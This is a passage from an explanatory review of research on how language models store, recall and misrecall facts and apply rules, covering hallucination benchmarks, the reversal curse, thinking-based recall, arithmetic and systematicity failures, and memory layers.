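hallucination rate = wrong answers / questions not answered correctly

The second denominator includes partly correct answers and abstentions. This hallucination rate measures how often a model gives a wrong answer when it fails to give the right one. Kalai and Vempala's bound applies to a different rate, the share of false statements in everything a model writes.

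When Artificial Analysis launched *AA-Omniscience* in November 2025, Grok 4 and GPT-5 had the highest accuracy, at 39%. Claude Fable 5 reached 65% on a later leaderboard that used the original questions. Claude Fable 5.2 currently leads *AA-Omniscience v1.1* with 79%.

| Model | Questions | Correct | Wrong | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.5 Haiku | original | 16% | 22% | 26% |
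| GPT-5 | original | 39% | 49% | 81% |
| Grok 4 | original | 39% | 39% | 64% |
| Claude Fable 5 | original | 65% | 22% | 63% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | version 1.1 | 79% | 12% | 57% |

The shares of wrong answers follow from the published figures, as do the hallucination rates in the last two rows.

According to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, version 1.1 has 3,000 questions. It drops those that had become too easy and adds some new and corrected ones, so its scores are not directly comparable with earlier ones. Most models score lower on the new set, so the change of questions is unlikely to explain the rise to 79%. The fairest comparison is between 39% and 65% on the original questions. Better grading may account for a little of that difference, since Artificial Analysis (2026) reported slightly higher scores after an update in August.

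The share of wrong answers fell from 39% for Grok 4 to 22% for Claude Fable 5, while the hallucination rate stayed almost the same. Claude Fable 5 makes fewer errors because it recalls more of the answers. When it cannot recall one, it still gives a wrong answer about as often as Grok 4 did.

A low hallucination rate, by contrast, does not require a large model. On version 1.1, two Gemini 4 models have the lowest rates, at 4% each, followed by LFM3-1.7B, which has only 1.7 billion parameters, at 8%. On the original questions, MiniCPM5-1B had the lowest rate, at 1%. A model achieves such a rate by declining most of the questions it can't answer, and learning to decline takes far less storage than learning the answers.

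The rate can also change abruptly between generations from the same developer. In Li's three hardest tiers, GPT-4.1 gave a wrong answer to at least 98% of the questions it did not answer correctly, while the small versions of GPT-5 did so for 3 to 4%.

Among open models at the launch of Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* (2025), larger ones tended to be more accurate but not always more reliable. The article notes that Llama 3.1, with 405 billion parameters, beat versions of Kimi K2 that had more parameters on a score that penalizes wrong answers, because it guessed less. It also reports Elon Musk's statement that Grok 4 has 3 trillion parameters. This falls within Li's range of 0.6 to 6.3 trillion, but the range is so wide that the match is only weak support for it.

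### Size, data, training and refusals

None of these studies varied model size alone. Developers often train larger models on more data, and newer models differ from older ones in data quality and training length. Any of these differences can affect recall, as the number of exposures did in Allen-Zhu and Li's experiments. Smith and colleagues found differences in quality of up to 0.23 between models with the same number of parameters.

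Their measure of topic frequency is also indirect, because they could count the published works on a topic but not the texts about it in any model's training data. A topic with more works also has more facts to learn, so ten times as many works do not mean ten times as many exposures to each fact.

Refusals can distort the results even more. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 72.6% on Li's test, while its successor, Claude Sonnet 4, scored 51.1%. Much of this gap probably reflects a greater reluctance to answer, since Claude Sonnet 4 declined 85% of the questions in the fifth tier and the older model declined 15%. The newer model would appear to be about 22 times smaller if its size were estimated from Li's line. A model may also fail to recall a fact that it has stored.

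Refusals could hide a gain in knowledge over time as well, if newer open models decline to answer more often. This is unlikely to explain the whole result, because the trend was also flat in the first version of the paper, where a refusal scored better than a wrong answer.

Researchers can separate these causes only by training their own models and varying fact frequency and parameter count independently, as Gu and colleagues did with invented biographies. They found that larger models learn rarer facts, which is more direct evidence for an effect of size than any comparison of public models.

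## Facts that are stored but not recalled

A model that gets someone's birthday wrong may still have the right date in its weights. The date is arbitrary, but finding it when a question differs in wording or order from the training text is a general skill that works the same way for everyone's birthday. A model has stored a fact if it can reproduce the fact in its original context, and it recalls the fact if it can also answer ordinary questions about it.

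### Biographies in a single wording

Before they measured capacity, Allen-Zhu and Li showed that a model can store facts without being able to recall them. They trained models from scratch on biographies of 100,000 invented people. Each person had one six-sentence biography, which gave the birth date, birth city, university, major, employer and city of work, always in that order. After hundreds of passes through these texts, the researchers trained the models further on questions and answers about half of the people, then tested them with questions about the other half.

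When completing a biography, the models got the first token of each fact right more than 99% of the time. Yet they correctly answered only 9.7% of the questions about the second group. More parameters and longer training did not help. The largest model had 682 million parameters, enough, at 2 bits each, to hold more than a hundred times the information in the biographies.

Accuracy rose to 96.6% when each person had five biographies that differed in both wording and sentence order. Varying only the wording gave 41%, and putting the same six sentences in five different orders gave 70%.

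To find out why, Allen-Zhu and Li trained a simple classifier to read facts from a model's internal state at various points in a biography. In a model trained on one biography per person, the classifier identified the employer nearly 100% of the time at the word just before it, but only about 2% of the time at earlier points. The model had apparently learned something like "born on October 2, 1996, and studied at MIT, so works at Meta". A question supplies only the name, without the other details the model needs to produce the employer. Birth dates were an exception, and the model answered 33% of questions about them correctly, because they came directly after the name. In models trained on five varied biographies per person, the classifier could read almost every fact as soon as the name was complete.

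When only some people had varied biographies, the model also became better at answering questions about those who had just one. Mixing questions about half of the people into the original training also worked. The model then answered 86.6% of questions about the other half correctly, even when each biography had a single wording. Neither change added facts about the people in the test questions, so the models must have learned a more general way of linking facts to names.

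### The reversal curse

Varied wording is not enough if every version states the fact in the same order. In *The Reversal Curse*, Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023) trained the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 on short statements about invented celebrities, such as who directed a certain film. The name always came before the description in one set of 30 facts and after it in another. Each fact appeared in 30 wordings, all in the same order.

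| Order in training | Accuracy in the same order | Accuracy in reverse |
|---|---|---|
| Name, then description | 50.0% | 0.0% |
| Description, then name | 96.7% | 0.1% |

If the training data gave a description only after the name, the model, when prompted with the description, assigned the right name no more probability than a random one. Smaller models failed in the same way. Adding other facts to the training data in both orders did not help, nor did using a much larger dataset. Berglund and colleagues note that Allen-Zhu and Li found the same failure in models trained from scratch.

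The reversed fact is not arbitrary for a model that has stored the original, because it contains no new information. Models can reverse a statement that appears in the prompt, but they do not apply this rule to facts they have stored. Lu and colleagues' models likewise saved no capacity when they learned companies' registration numbers in both directions.

Berglund and colleagues tested GPT-4 on real celebrities, and it named a celebrity's parent 79% of the time. When they gave it the parent's name from each of the 1,573 pairs it had identified, it named the child only 33% of the time. For example, it could name Tom Cruise's mother, Mary Lee Pfeiffer, but could not name her son. This evidence is less direct, because nobody outside OpenAI knows how often each fact appeared in each order in the training data.

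Later work showed that the curse depends on how a model learns. According to *An Analysis and Mitigation of the Reversal Curse* (2023), GLM, which has a different training objective from standard language models, scored about 80% on a reversal task where Llama scored 0%. *A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* (2026) studies models that learn to fill in hidden words anywhere in a text. It also warns against testing invalid reversals, such as concluding from "Ana is a doctor" that any doctor is Ana.

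In *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse*, Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues (2024) trained standard models on each text both forwards and backwards, leaving names intact. This greatly improved the models' performance on reversal tasks. They argue that ordinary training does not solve the problem even with trillions of tokens, because so many facts are rare.

These methods may not teach a model to reverse facts in general. Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry (2026), in *The Illusion of Latent Generalization*, compared two of them on four reversal tests. Models succeeded only if training had explicitly required them to predict the entity that answers the reversed question. Their internal states also suggested that they had stored the two directions as separate entries. If so, these methods overcome the curse by making the model store each fact twice, which uses more capacity.

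### Learning by rote first

Recall can also improve after a model has memorized facts in a form that doesn't resemble a question. In *Rote Learning Considered Useful*, Wu, Das and colleagues (2026) trained a language model with 1.5 billion parameters on 500 invented facts covering five relations, such as "mother" and "author". Each fact was a name, a meaningless token for the relation, and the answer. After 20 passes, the model answered 36% of ordinary questions correctly.

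The researchers then trained the model for one more pass on 50 facts per relation, using a single real question form such as "Who is Gene Finley's mother?" Accuracy on other wordings rose to 76%, and the improvement carried over to German, Spanish, Chinese and Japanese. In one test with 100 facts about authors, training on a single fact in a single wording produced 76% accuracy on new wordings. More rote learning also helped. With 50 example questions, accuracy on new wordings was 35% after three passes and 98% after ten.

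This seems to contradict the experiment with biographies, where training on questions about half of the people barely helped the model answer questions about the rest. A likely reason is that in Wu and colleagues' data the answer always follows the name and the relation token, so the model can link it only to those two. Their models had also already learned from ordinary text how people ask questions. The relation token mattered, because models that memorized only pairs of names could not answer the questions later.

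Reversed questions remained harder. Training the model to answer them for some of the memorized facts about mothers raised its accuracy on the other facts from 0% to only 26%.

### Stored and recalled facts in 13 models

In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) measured storage and recall separately in 13 models from Google and OpenAI. They used an automated procedure to select 2,150 facts from the opening paragraphs of Wikipedia articles, discarding facts that seemed easy to guess from the preceding text. One selected fact is that three former members of Friends Again formed the band Love and Money with the bassist Bobby Paterson.

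To test storage, they gave a model the article up to the words "along with bassist" and had it continue. In a second version, they replaced the unfinished sentence with a direct question. A model that passed either test counted as having stored the fact. To test recall, they asked four questions without the article, two about the bassist's name and two about the band's name. A model had to pass all four. It answered each question eight times and passed that question if more than half of its gradable answers were correct.

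Calderon and colleagues turned thinking off for the storage tests so that models could not work out an answer. They ran the recall tests with and without thinking. The table gives percentages of all facts.

| Model | Stored | Recalled without thinking | Recalled only with thinking | Stored but never recalled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 98.1 | 72.2 | 14.9 | 10.9 |
| GPT-5 | 95.3 | 61.6 | 21.5 | 12.2 |
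| GPT-4.1 | 95.6 | 65.7 | 10.3 | 19.6 |
| Gemma 3, 27 billion parameters | 76.4 | 36.2 | 8.6 | 31.6 |
| Gemma 3, 4 billion | 42.9 | 10.4 | 3.6 | 28.9 |
| Gemma 3, 1 billion | 14.3 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 13.0 |

Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5 had stored nearly all the facts, but without thinking they failed to recall a quarter to a third of the total. With thinking, Gemini 3 Pro recalled 58% of the stored facts it had previously failed to recall, and GPT-5 recalled 64%. Across all the models trained to think, the range was 40 to 65%.

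Rare facts were especially hard to recall. Gemini 3 Pro had stored 94.5% of the facts from the least-viewed fifth of the articles and 99.5% of those from the most-viewed fifth. Without thinking, it recalled 63.3% of the stored facts from the least-viewed fifth and 84.6% of those from the most-viewed fifth.

Part of the gap between storage and recall exists because the standard for recall is much stricter. If a model had an independent 90% chance of passing each test, it would pass at least one of two tests 99% of the time, but all of four tests only 66% of the time. The actual results are not independent. Rewording a question made no significant difference, but its direction mattered. GPT-5 passed both direct questions for 82.9% of the facts it had stored, both reverse questions for 74%, and all four for only 65%.

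On multiple-choice questions, the reverse direction was no harder than the direct one. Calderon and colleagues conclude that models store the connection in both directions but fail to recall it in reverse. However, a multiple-choice question lists the band among the options, so a model may be using the original direction, starting from each band and checking whether it leads to the bassist.

They also argue that adding parameters improves storage more than recall. In the Gemma family, the share of facts that a model had stored but could not recall without thinking rose from 13.5% with 1 billion parameters to 40.2% with 27 billion. But the larger model had stored far more facts, and it could recall 47% of them without thinking, compared with 6% for the smaller model.

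### Does completing a passage show storage?

The storage test supplies about 100 words of context, and a model might guess the answer from them. Calderon and colleagues tried to remove guessable facts, but they report no control using passages the models had never read. The smallest Gemma model passed the test on only 14% of the facts, so most of the answers are not obvious from the context. But a larger model can make better guesses, which could inflate its score.

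For most facts, other evidence supports the passage test's result. A model that answers all four questions without the article, with or without thinking, has very probably stored the fact. Only the 11% of facts that Gemini 3 Pro never recalled rely on the passage test alone.

A model that completes a sentence correctly may still have stored the fact in a less useful way. If it has seen only one wording, it may have linked the employer to the preceding sentences and not to the person, as in Allen-Zhu and Li's experiments with biographies. The employer is then stored in the weights, but in those experiments further training on questions about other people did almost nothing to help the model answer questions about this person.

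*LMs as Task-Specific Knowledge Bases* (2026) presents evidence that a model uses different parameters for the same fact in different tasks. A model that completes a passage but fails a question about the same fact may therefore lack a second copy of the fact, which it would need to answer the question. Describing the fact as "stored but not recalled" would then be misleading, because missing storage would be part of the problem.

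### Why thinking helps with one-step questions

Thinking before answering can help a model recall a fact, such as where a band first played, though it is less clear why this helps than why writing out the steps helps with a long multiplication. Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking to Recall*, studied three models whose thinking they could switch on and off. They sampled up to 100 answers per question and measured the share of questions with at least one correct answer. Thinking raised this share for all three models on two sets of factual questions, in some cases nearly doubling it. Questions that required several steps did not benefit more than simple ones.

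They identified two mechanisms by which thinking helps Gemini 2.5 Flash recall facts. One is extra computation. A transformer has a fixed number of layers, but each token it generates lets it process the question further. To isolate this effect, they replaced the model's thinking with the sentence "Let me think." repeated to the same length. With this filler, single-try accuracy rose from 20.6% without thinking to 26.2% on SimpleQA Verified, a set of difficult questions, and from 45.7% to 55.4% on EntityQuestions, a simpler set. Writing the sentence only once helped less. On SimpleQA Verified, filler of up to about 2,000 tokens helped, but longer filler reduced accuracy, and no amount matched real thinking.

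The other mechanism is priming, in which recalling related facts makes the answer easier to retrieve. When asked for the tenth king of Nepal with thinking switched off, the model gave a wrong name, but with thinking on it listed the kings in order and reached the right one. Gekhman and colleagues extracted the recalled facts from the model's thinking, removed any that gave away the answer, and gave the model the rest with thinking switched off. This recovered most of the benefit of thinking, while filler of similar length helped much less. For the Nepalese kings, the first nine names were enough for the model to recall the tenth.

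Priming can also mislead a model, because the related facts it recalls may be wrong. On SimpleQA Verified, answers were correct 41.4% of the time when all the checked facts in the thinking were true, and 26.4% when at least one was false. On EntityQuestions, the figures were 71.1% and 32.2%. Hard questions could cause both false facts and wrong answers, so Gekhman and colleagues also compared different attempts at the same question and found a smaller difference. Keeping only the attempts with correct facts would have raised accuracy from 27.9% to 31.3% on SimpleQA Verified and from 56.9% to 59.8% on EntityQuestions, but the researchers had to use web search to check the facts.

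Models that have not been specially trained to think before answering benefit less from doing so. When Calderon and colleagues prompted the three larger Gemma models to reason first, the models' answers became more varied. The models more often gave a correct answer at least once in eight tries, but less often gave one consistently.

Models trained to think before answering may still not use that thinking well for recall, since developers mostly train them to think about mathematics and programming. Ma and Hewitt (2026), in *Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models*, tested GPT-OSS-20B, an open model with 20 billion parameters. Thinking raised its score on trivia questions from 45.2 to 60.1%, and its score on mathematics problems from 25.9 to 80.9%. Further training that rewarded correct trivia answers raised the trivia score to 70.0%. After this training, the model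 often just reached the right answer sooner, without noticeably better reasoning.

### Common facts and much rarer ones

Li found that accuracy on obscure facts keeps rising with the number of parameters, even though adding parameters should do little for storage if the best models have already stored nearly every fact.

The two studies mostly test different facts. Calderon and colleagues used the opening paragraphs of Wikipedia articles, which developers are likely to train on and other texts often repeat. By Allen-Zhu and Li's estimate of capacity, the largest models should have ample room for these facts. Li's hardest questions include some about computer scientists with only 10 to 50 citations. Few texts mention these people, so a model may never have stored anything about them.

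However, many of Li's other questions are about institutions and places that have Wikipedia articles, and the test grades only the answers. Larger models may therefore do better partly because they recall stored facts better, as in the Gemma family.

The effects of thinking suggest that models have not stored many of the rarest facts. Thinking recovers about half of the stored Wikipedia facts that models cannot recall directly, but it added nothing in Li's hardest tier. Similarly, Ma and Hewitt's training raised the trivia score by 9.9 percentage points, but raised the score on SimpleQA, whose questions are much harder, only from 3.5 to 4.1%. If the model had stored many of the SimpleQA answers, better recall should have produced a larger gain. This evidence is indirect, because a model trained on only one wording of a fact may have stored it in a form that thinking cannot reach.

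A more direct test would apply both of Calderon and colleagues' measures to much rarer facts, using open models of several sizes trained on the same public data. Researchers could then count how often each fact appears in the data and in how many wordings, and compare facts that appear once, ten times and a hundred times. They would also need similar passages absent from the data, to measure how often the models guess correctly.

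If models are no better at completing passages they have read than unfamiliar ones, they have probably not stored the facts, and more parameters or more repetition would be the most likely remedy. If they complete the familiar passages much better but still fail questions about the facts, varied wording, practice with questions, or thinking before answering would be more promising.

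## Errors on questions that a rule settles

Kalai and Vempala's lower limit on hallucination doesn't apply to sums or other questions that a rule settles. Language models have still made many errors on such questions, including on tasks that children can do.

A model may get such a question wrong because it never learned the rule, because it applies the rule unreliably, or because the answer takes more steps than the model carries out before replying. The pattern of errors helps to distinguish these causes. A model that lacks the rule fails on whole classes of cases, such as all numbers above a certain length, however often it tries. A model that applies the rule unreliably may answer a question correctly on one try and wrongly on the next, or fail when the question is reworded. A model that takes too few steps does better when it can write out its working.

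### Counting the letters in a word

Kalai and colleagues asked several models how many Ds are in "DEEPSEEK" and told them to reply with just the number. The correct answer is 1. In ten attempts, DeepSeek-V3 always answered 2 or 3. Meta AI and Claude 3.7 Sonnet did about as badly in May 2025, with some answers as high as 7.

The mistake looks absurd to a person, who sees eight letters. A language model receives tokens, and it may receive this word as D, EEP, SEE and K. Each token reaches the network as a code number that does not indicate its spelling. The model therefore has to learn from text, and store, the fact that EEP consists of two Es and a P, whereas counting is a rule.

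A model needs few parameters to store the spellings of its tokens. If a vocabulary has 100,000 tokens of six letters each, at 4.7 bits per letter, the spellings total about 2.8 million bits, or 1.4 million parameters at 2 bits per parameter. But people seldom spell words out in writing, so a model may have stored a spelling without being able to use it to count letters.

To answer immediately, the model has to look up four spellings and count the Ds within a fixed number of layers. If it first writes D-E-E-P-S-E-E-K, each letter becomes a separate token, and the model can check them one at a time. DeepSeek-R1, which reasons in this way before it answers, counted the letters reliably. It has as many parameters as DeepSeek-V3, so the improvement came from training to reason and more computation when answering, not from size. Writing out the letters can't help a model that has stored the wrong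 spelling.

### Long multiplication

Multiplying two three-digit numbers by hand requires nine single-digit products, and multiplying two four-digit numbers requires sixteen. The carries must then be added from right to left. A model that answers immediately must write the leftmost digit first, although that digit can depend on carries from all the other columns.

In *Faith and Fate* (2023), Dziri, Lu and colleagues asked GPT-4 to multiply numbers without writing out the steps. It got 59% right with three-digit numbers and 4% with four-digit ones. Worked examples that spelled out the steps raised the three-digit score to 92%, but accuracy still collapsed on much longer problems.

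Dziri and colleagues also trained GPT-3 further on about 1.8 million multiplication problems. It became almost perfect on numbers of the lengths it had been trained on but failed on longer ones. Its answers were more often right when the intermediate steps had been common in its training data. They concluded that the models were matching pieces of a calculation to familiar pieces and had not learned the general procedure.

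Even a model that knows the procedure will fail on long problems if it occasionally slips. If each step is correct with probability p, independently of the others, then

P(all m steps correct) = pᵐ

If a network gets each step right 99% of the time, it will get a 20-step calculation right 82% of the time and a 200-step calculation right 13% of the time.

A model can sometimes do without writing the steps down. In *From Explicit CoT to Implicit CoT*, Deng, Choi and Shieber (2024) trained GPT-2 Small, which has only 12 layers, on multiplication with full working and then gradually removed the working from the training examples. The model learned to multiply nine-digit numbers directly with up to 99% accuracy, while ordinary training did not get it past four digits. The network therefore had enough layers to multiply numbers of this length, but ordinary training had not taught it to use them.

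### Familiar answers and familiar problems

Two other demonstrations from the same period showed that models did better when the answer or the problem was familiar. In *Embers of Autoregression*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023) asked GPT-4 to decode sentences written with each letter shifted 13 places along the alphabet. The same rule decodes every sentence, but GPT-4 decoded 51% of the messages when the answer was a likely sequence of words and 13% when it was an unlikely one.

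A model that decodes every letter correctly should do equally well on likely and unlikely sentences. If the decoding is uncertain, however, the model can produce a common sentence instead of the right one. OpenAI's o1-preview, one of the first models trained to reason at length, still showed this effect in a 2024 follow-up study. It decoded 92% of the most likely messages and 47% of the least likely.

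*GSM-Symbolic* (Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues, 2024) turned 100 school mathematics problems into templates and generated 50 versions of each by changing names and numbers. Some small models scored several percentage points lower on the new versions, which is consistent with their having partly memorized the originals. GPT-4o's score fell by only 0.3 points.

Irrelevant details lowered accuracy more, by up to 65 points, and by 17.5 points even for o1-preview. In one problem, Oliver picks kiwis on three days, and five of Sunday's kiwis are smaller than average. Some models subtracted the five small kiwis from the total. These models could do the arithmetic, but they applied a habit from other school problems, where nearly every number is needed for the answer.

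### Elementary questions in late 2026

In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) tested whether current models still make such slips. They wrote 544 questions that most people find easy, in families of four closely related variants. One question asks how many of the coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. Another asks for the color of the third letter of each word in a neon sign.

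The five best of 18 models answered 96 to 98% of the questions correctly on a single try, and with four tries they could solve every family of question variants. But when a family counted only if the model was consistently right across repeated tries and all the variants, their average fell to 85.8%. *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions* (Faisal, 2026) attributes the best score, 92.4%, to GPT-6.2 Astra. Across all 18 models, the share of families solved within four tries exceeded the share solved consistently by 7.6 to 80.1 percentage points.

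Most of this gap seems to arise because models know the rules but apply them unreliably. Some of it may be luck, since a model that can't count the mugs might still guess the number in one of four tries. The questions are also harder for models than typical easy questions, because Kelly and colleagues kept an opening question only if at least one of five models from earlier in 2026 got it wrong.

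Even with this selection, only three of the 136 families test basic arithmetic, and another eight ask the model to manipulate symbols strictly by rule, as in a cipher. The old demonstrations no longer describe what the best models usually get wrong. Language models can also help with far harder mathematics: Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, used the company's Claude to prove the generalized Riemann hypothesis, and Rubinstein confirmed the result with separate computer checks in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Kelly and colleagues contrast such work with the elementary failures.

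Of the remaining wrong answers, 73% involved visual perception. Extra reasoning before the answer helped much less with these than with text and symbols, probably because it can't recover a detail the model missed in the picture. Counting mugs follows the same rule as counting letters, but a model that applies the rule correctly can still get the wrong answer if it misperceives the objects. *HumanSightBench* (2026), a set of 2,876 visual questions that people find easy, also reveals consistent weaknesses.

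### Working out the rules of a new game

The tests so far used familiar rules. ARC-AGI-3 instead consists of turn-based puzzle games without instructions, so players have to discover the rules and the goal by trial and error. People can solve all of the games. When the test launched in March 2026, the ARC Prize Foundation's paper *ARC-AGI-3* reported that leading models scored below 1%.

Part of the problem was that models lost their own reasoning between turns. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (July 2026) described letting GPT-5.6 keep that reasoning and condense a long history instead of dropping it. With both changes, GPT-5.6 solved all six levels of a game in which no leading model had got past the first.

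In September, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* compared two setups at several levels of reasoning effort. In the standard setup, the model carries forward only the notes it saves, while the adapted setup preserves its reasoning.

| Reasoning effort | Standard setup | Adapted setup |
|---|---|---|
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

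More reasoning raised the score in the standard setup but barely changed it in the other setup. It also lowered the total cost in the standard setup from about $48,000 to $26,000, because the model needed fewer actions to finish a game.

In *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model*, Constantin (2026) credits the higher score to the setup. The setup does explain the 37-point difference between the two best scores, since the model was the same. But preserving a model's reasoning doesn't give it the rules of a game, so GPT-6 Astra must have been able to work those out. Most of its errors in the standard setup came from losing track of what it had already done.

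Faisal (2026) reports in *ARC Prize 2026* that GPT-6.2 Astra had reached 100% in an adapted setup by November. It scored 70.3% in the standard setup, according to ARC Prize figures quoted in Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026). Claude Fable 5.2 scored 79% in the standard setup, according to Mowshowitz's *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (2026). Developers keep the size and training of these models secret, so outsiders can't tell how much of the rise since March came from parameters, data or training computation.

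While playing, GPT-6 Astra wrote down the mechanics of each game as logical rules, in its own shorthand. In *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, Marcus (2026) called this "*extraordinarily* vindicating", because he had long criticized purely statistical models and argued that AI needs symbolic models of the world. He thinks the key question is how robust the ability is outside such games.

### The systematicity challenge

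The strongest case for doubt dates from 1988, when the philosopher Jerry Fodor and the cognitive scientist Zenon Pylyshyn pointed out that human abilities come in related groups, a property they called systematicity. For example, anyone who understands "Ann introduced Bill to Claire" also understands "Bill introduced Claire to Ann". A system that manipulates symbols has this property by default, because it represents introducing and the three people separately and can rearrange them. A neural network might instead store each sentence as a separate entry.

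Brenden Lake and Marco Baroni reported in 2023 that they had met the challenge with a small transformer. They gave it a few examples from an invented language in which some words stand for colored discs and others for operations. If "fep" means a red disc and "blicket" means "three times", then "fep blicket" means three red discs. After training on many such languages, the network had to interpret new phrases in an unfamiliar one. These phrases used a color word that the examples had shown only on its own.

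Goodale and Mascarenhas (2026), in *Fodor and Pylyshyn's Systematicity Challenge Still Stands*, tested the best-performing version on 100 randomly generated phrases from the language Lake and Baroni used in their own evaluation, trying every assignment of words to colors. The network interpreted 51 phrases correctly every time, 24 some of the time and 25 never. For one phrase, accuracy was 62% when the color word shown only on its own meant green and 16% when it meant yellow, although the choice of color should make no difference.

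They then changed the rule "three times" to other numbers. In training, every operation had produced between two and eight discs. The network couldn't learn to repeat a disc nine times, or even once. It couldn't copy the answer even when one of the examples in its input contained it. New networks trained without any operations of length four failed on that length, even though their training included lengths three and five. Broader coverage alone didn't solve the problem, since a network trained evenly on all lengths from two to eight struggled to generalize at all.

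An earlier critique, *Fodor and Pylyshyn's Legacy* (Woydt, Wüst and colleagues, 2025), found that 179 of Lake and Baroni's 200 test languages used combinations of operations that had already occurred in training, apart from the choice of words and colors. The network could have succeeded on these by recognizing a familiar combination. In the three worst languages, it still got only 41 to 54% of the phrases right.

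These are clear cases of a rule that a network has not learned, but it is unclear how far they extend to other networks. Goodale and Mascarenhas conclude that current networks with general-purpose designs don't behave systematically, but they experimented only on one small network and close variants, all trained on a single narrow task. They also cite a score of 58% for GPT-4 on Lake and Baroni's task, but that model dates from 2023. They had no results from people on the new phrases, though they strongly suspect that people would do better.

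Fodor and Pylyshyn's other argument would hold even if a network made no errors. They accepted that a network could behave systematically, but asked for an explanation of why a mind with one of these abilities always has the others. A list of every possible sentence would produce the right behavior without explaining it. Researchers have a partial explanation for modular addition. A network trained with weight decay can end up adding all pairs of numbers by one method. Varma and colleagues argue that this happens because one method takes smaller weights than storing the answers separately. Their explanation covers a single operation in a small network, and nobody has a comparable one for language.

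### Rules described only in words

A language model can also receive a new rule as a description, without examples to imitate. In *LLMs are not stochastic parrots*, Zimmerman, Beauregard and colleagues (2026) described invented languages whose features are rare or unknown in real ones. The correct output is therefore often an unlikely sequence of words, which a model that only continued familiar patterns would tend to get wrong.

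GPT-4o, OLMo, a Llama base model, and Qwen with and without thinking each produced 50 outputs for every rule. For every rule in the initial results, at least one model showed clear signs of following it, and for most rules most models did. Some outputs exactly matched the answer key of a difficult translation task. Familiar wording still strongly influenced the outputs, and performance varied widely between models.

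This is good evidence against the claim that language models can only reproduce surface patterns, since one well-tested exception is enough to refute that claim, but it does not show that the models follow new rules reliably. Zimmerman and colleagues chose the models to cover different types of training, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of size or of thinking.

Models have acquired rules mainly through training. In the grokking experiments, models learned the rule when they were trained longer, and Gu and colleagues' models learned to calculate slopes only when the examples were common enough or the model was large enough.

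### Model size and different kinds of text

If parameters helped equally with everything, larger models would improve at the same rate on all kinds of text. Tan, Li and Shen (2026), in *Uncheatable Eval*, measured how well 80 base models predict newly published text, which they are unlikely to have memorized. Like Morris and colleagues, they counted the bits that a model needs to encode a text, and from these they calculated

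compression rate = 100 · (bits needed with the model) / (bits in the original file)

A lower rate is better. They fitted the results for each kind of text with

compression rate = a · Pᵇ + c

where P is the number of parameters in billions and c is the rate that the curve approaches as models grow. The exponent b was −0.317 for code and −0.146 for fiction.

According to these fits, going from 1 to 10 billion parameters lowers the rate from 7.2 to 5.6% for code and from 11.7 to 10.1% for fiction. Both drops are about 1.6 points, but this is about half of the distance to the eventual limit for code and less than a third for fiction.

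The results for encyclopedia articles suggest that size does not help more with rules than with arbitrary facts. These articles are full of names and dates, yet their exponent of −0.293 is close to that of code, which follows strict rules. When Tan and colleagues considered only the best models at each size, encyclopedia articles had the steepest exponent, at −0.575, and fiction again had the shallowest, at −0.244. Larger models store more facts, which helps them predict new articles on related subjects.

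Fiction is also a poor stand-in for arbitrary facts, because much of what makes a new novel hard to predict is the author's free choice, which no model could have stored. Code mixes names that programmers choose freely with brackets that the syntax requires. A comparison of rules with arbitrary facts would have to score these two kinds of token separately within the same text.

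## Adding memory, looking facts up and declining to answer

A larger standard transformer has more storage and also does more computation per token, so a higher score does not show which of the two helped. Some designs add parameters but very little computation. If facts need storage and rules need computation, such designs should improve factual recall more than reasoning.

### Mixtures of experts

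*Mixture of Parrots* (Jelassi, Mohri and colleagues, 2024) compared mixtures of experts with dense models, which use all their parameters for every token. In one experiment, models had to memorize a phone book of random five-letter names and eight-digit numbers. The size of the largest book a model could learn with at least 90% accuracy depended on the model's total number of parameters, however few of them were active. One mixture with 42 million active parameters outperformed a dense model with ten times as many.

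In another experiment, models had to find the shortest path between two points on a map of 50 linked points. The test maps were new, so memorizing the training maps did not help. Adding experts improved accuracy little, while widening a dense model, which also adds computation, consistently raised it.

Jelassi and colleagues proved a similar contrast for one-layer transformers. To memorize arbitrary labels for n random inputs, a dense model needs about n parameters, all of them active. If each token is a list of m numbers, a mixture-of-experts model needs only about √(nm) active parameters, because each expert can store the labels for a small share of the inputs. With n at one million and m at 100, that is roughly 10,000 active parameters, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors. But a mixture that is too narrow cannot work out whether two points in a graph share a neighbor, however many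 experts it has, while a sufficiently wide dense model can.

Jelassi and colleagues then trained language models on about 65 billion tokens. The mixtures did about as well as dense models with the same total parameters on questions about world knowledge, but worse on common-sense and mathematics questions. A dense model of the same total size does far more computation per token, so this result doesn't show that experts harm reasoning. When the researchers instead compared models that predicted held-out text equally well, the mixtures were better on knowledge and about equal on reasoning.

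### Memory layers

A memory layer takes the separation further. Like the feed-forward layers that Geva and colleagues described, it has keys and values, but it uses only the few values whose keys best match the input:

output = Σ sᵢ · vᵢ, summed over the k best-matching keys

The weights sᵢ reflect how well each key matches the input. Comparing it with millions of keys would be slow, so *Large Memory Layers with Product Keys* (2019) builds each key from two halves. With 1,024 versions of each half, 2,048 comparisons are enough to search about a million keys. A 12-layer transformer with one such memory outperformed a 24-layer transformer and ran twice as fast.

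In *Memory Layers at Scale*, Berges, Oğuz and colleagues at Meta (2024) replaced three feed-forward layers of a 1.3-billion-parameter model with memory layers that share one store. Natural Questions and TriviaQA test factual recall, PIQA tests physical common sense, and OpenBookQA tests elementary science.

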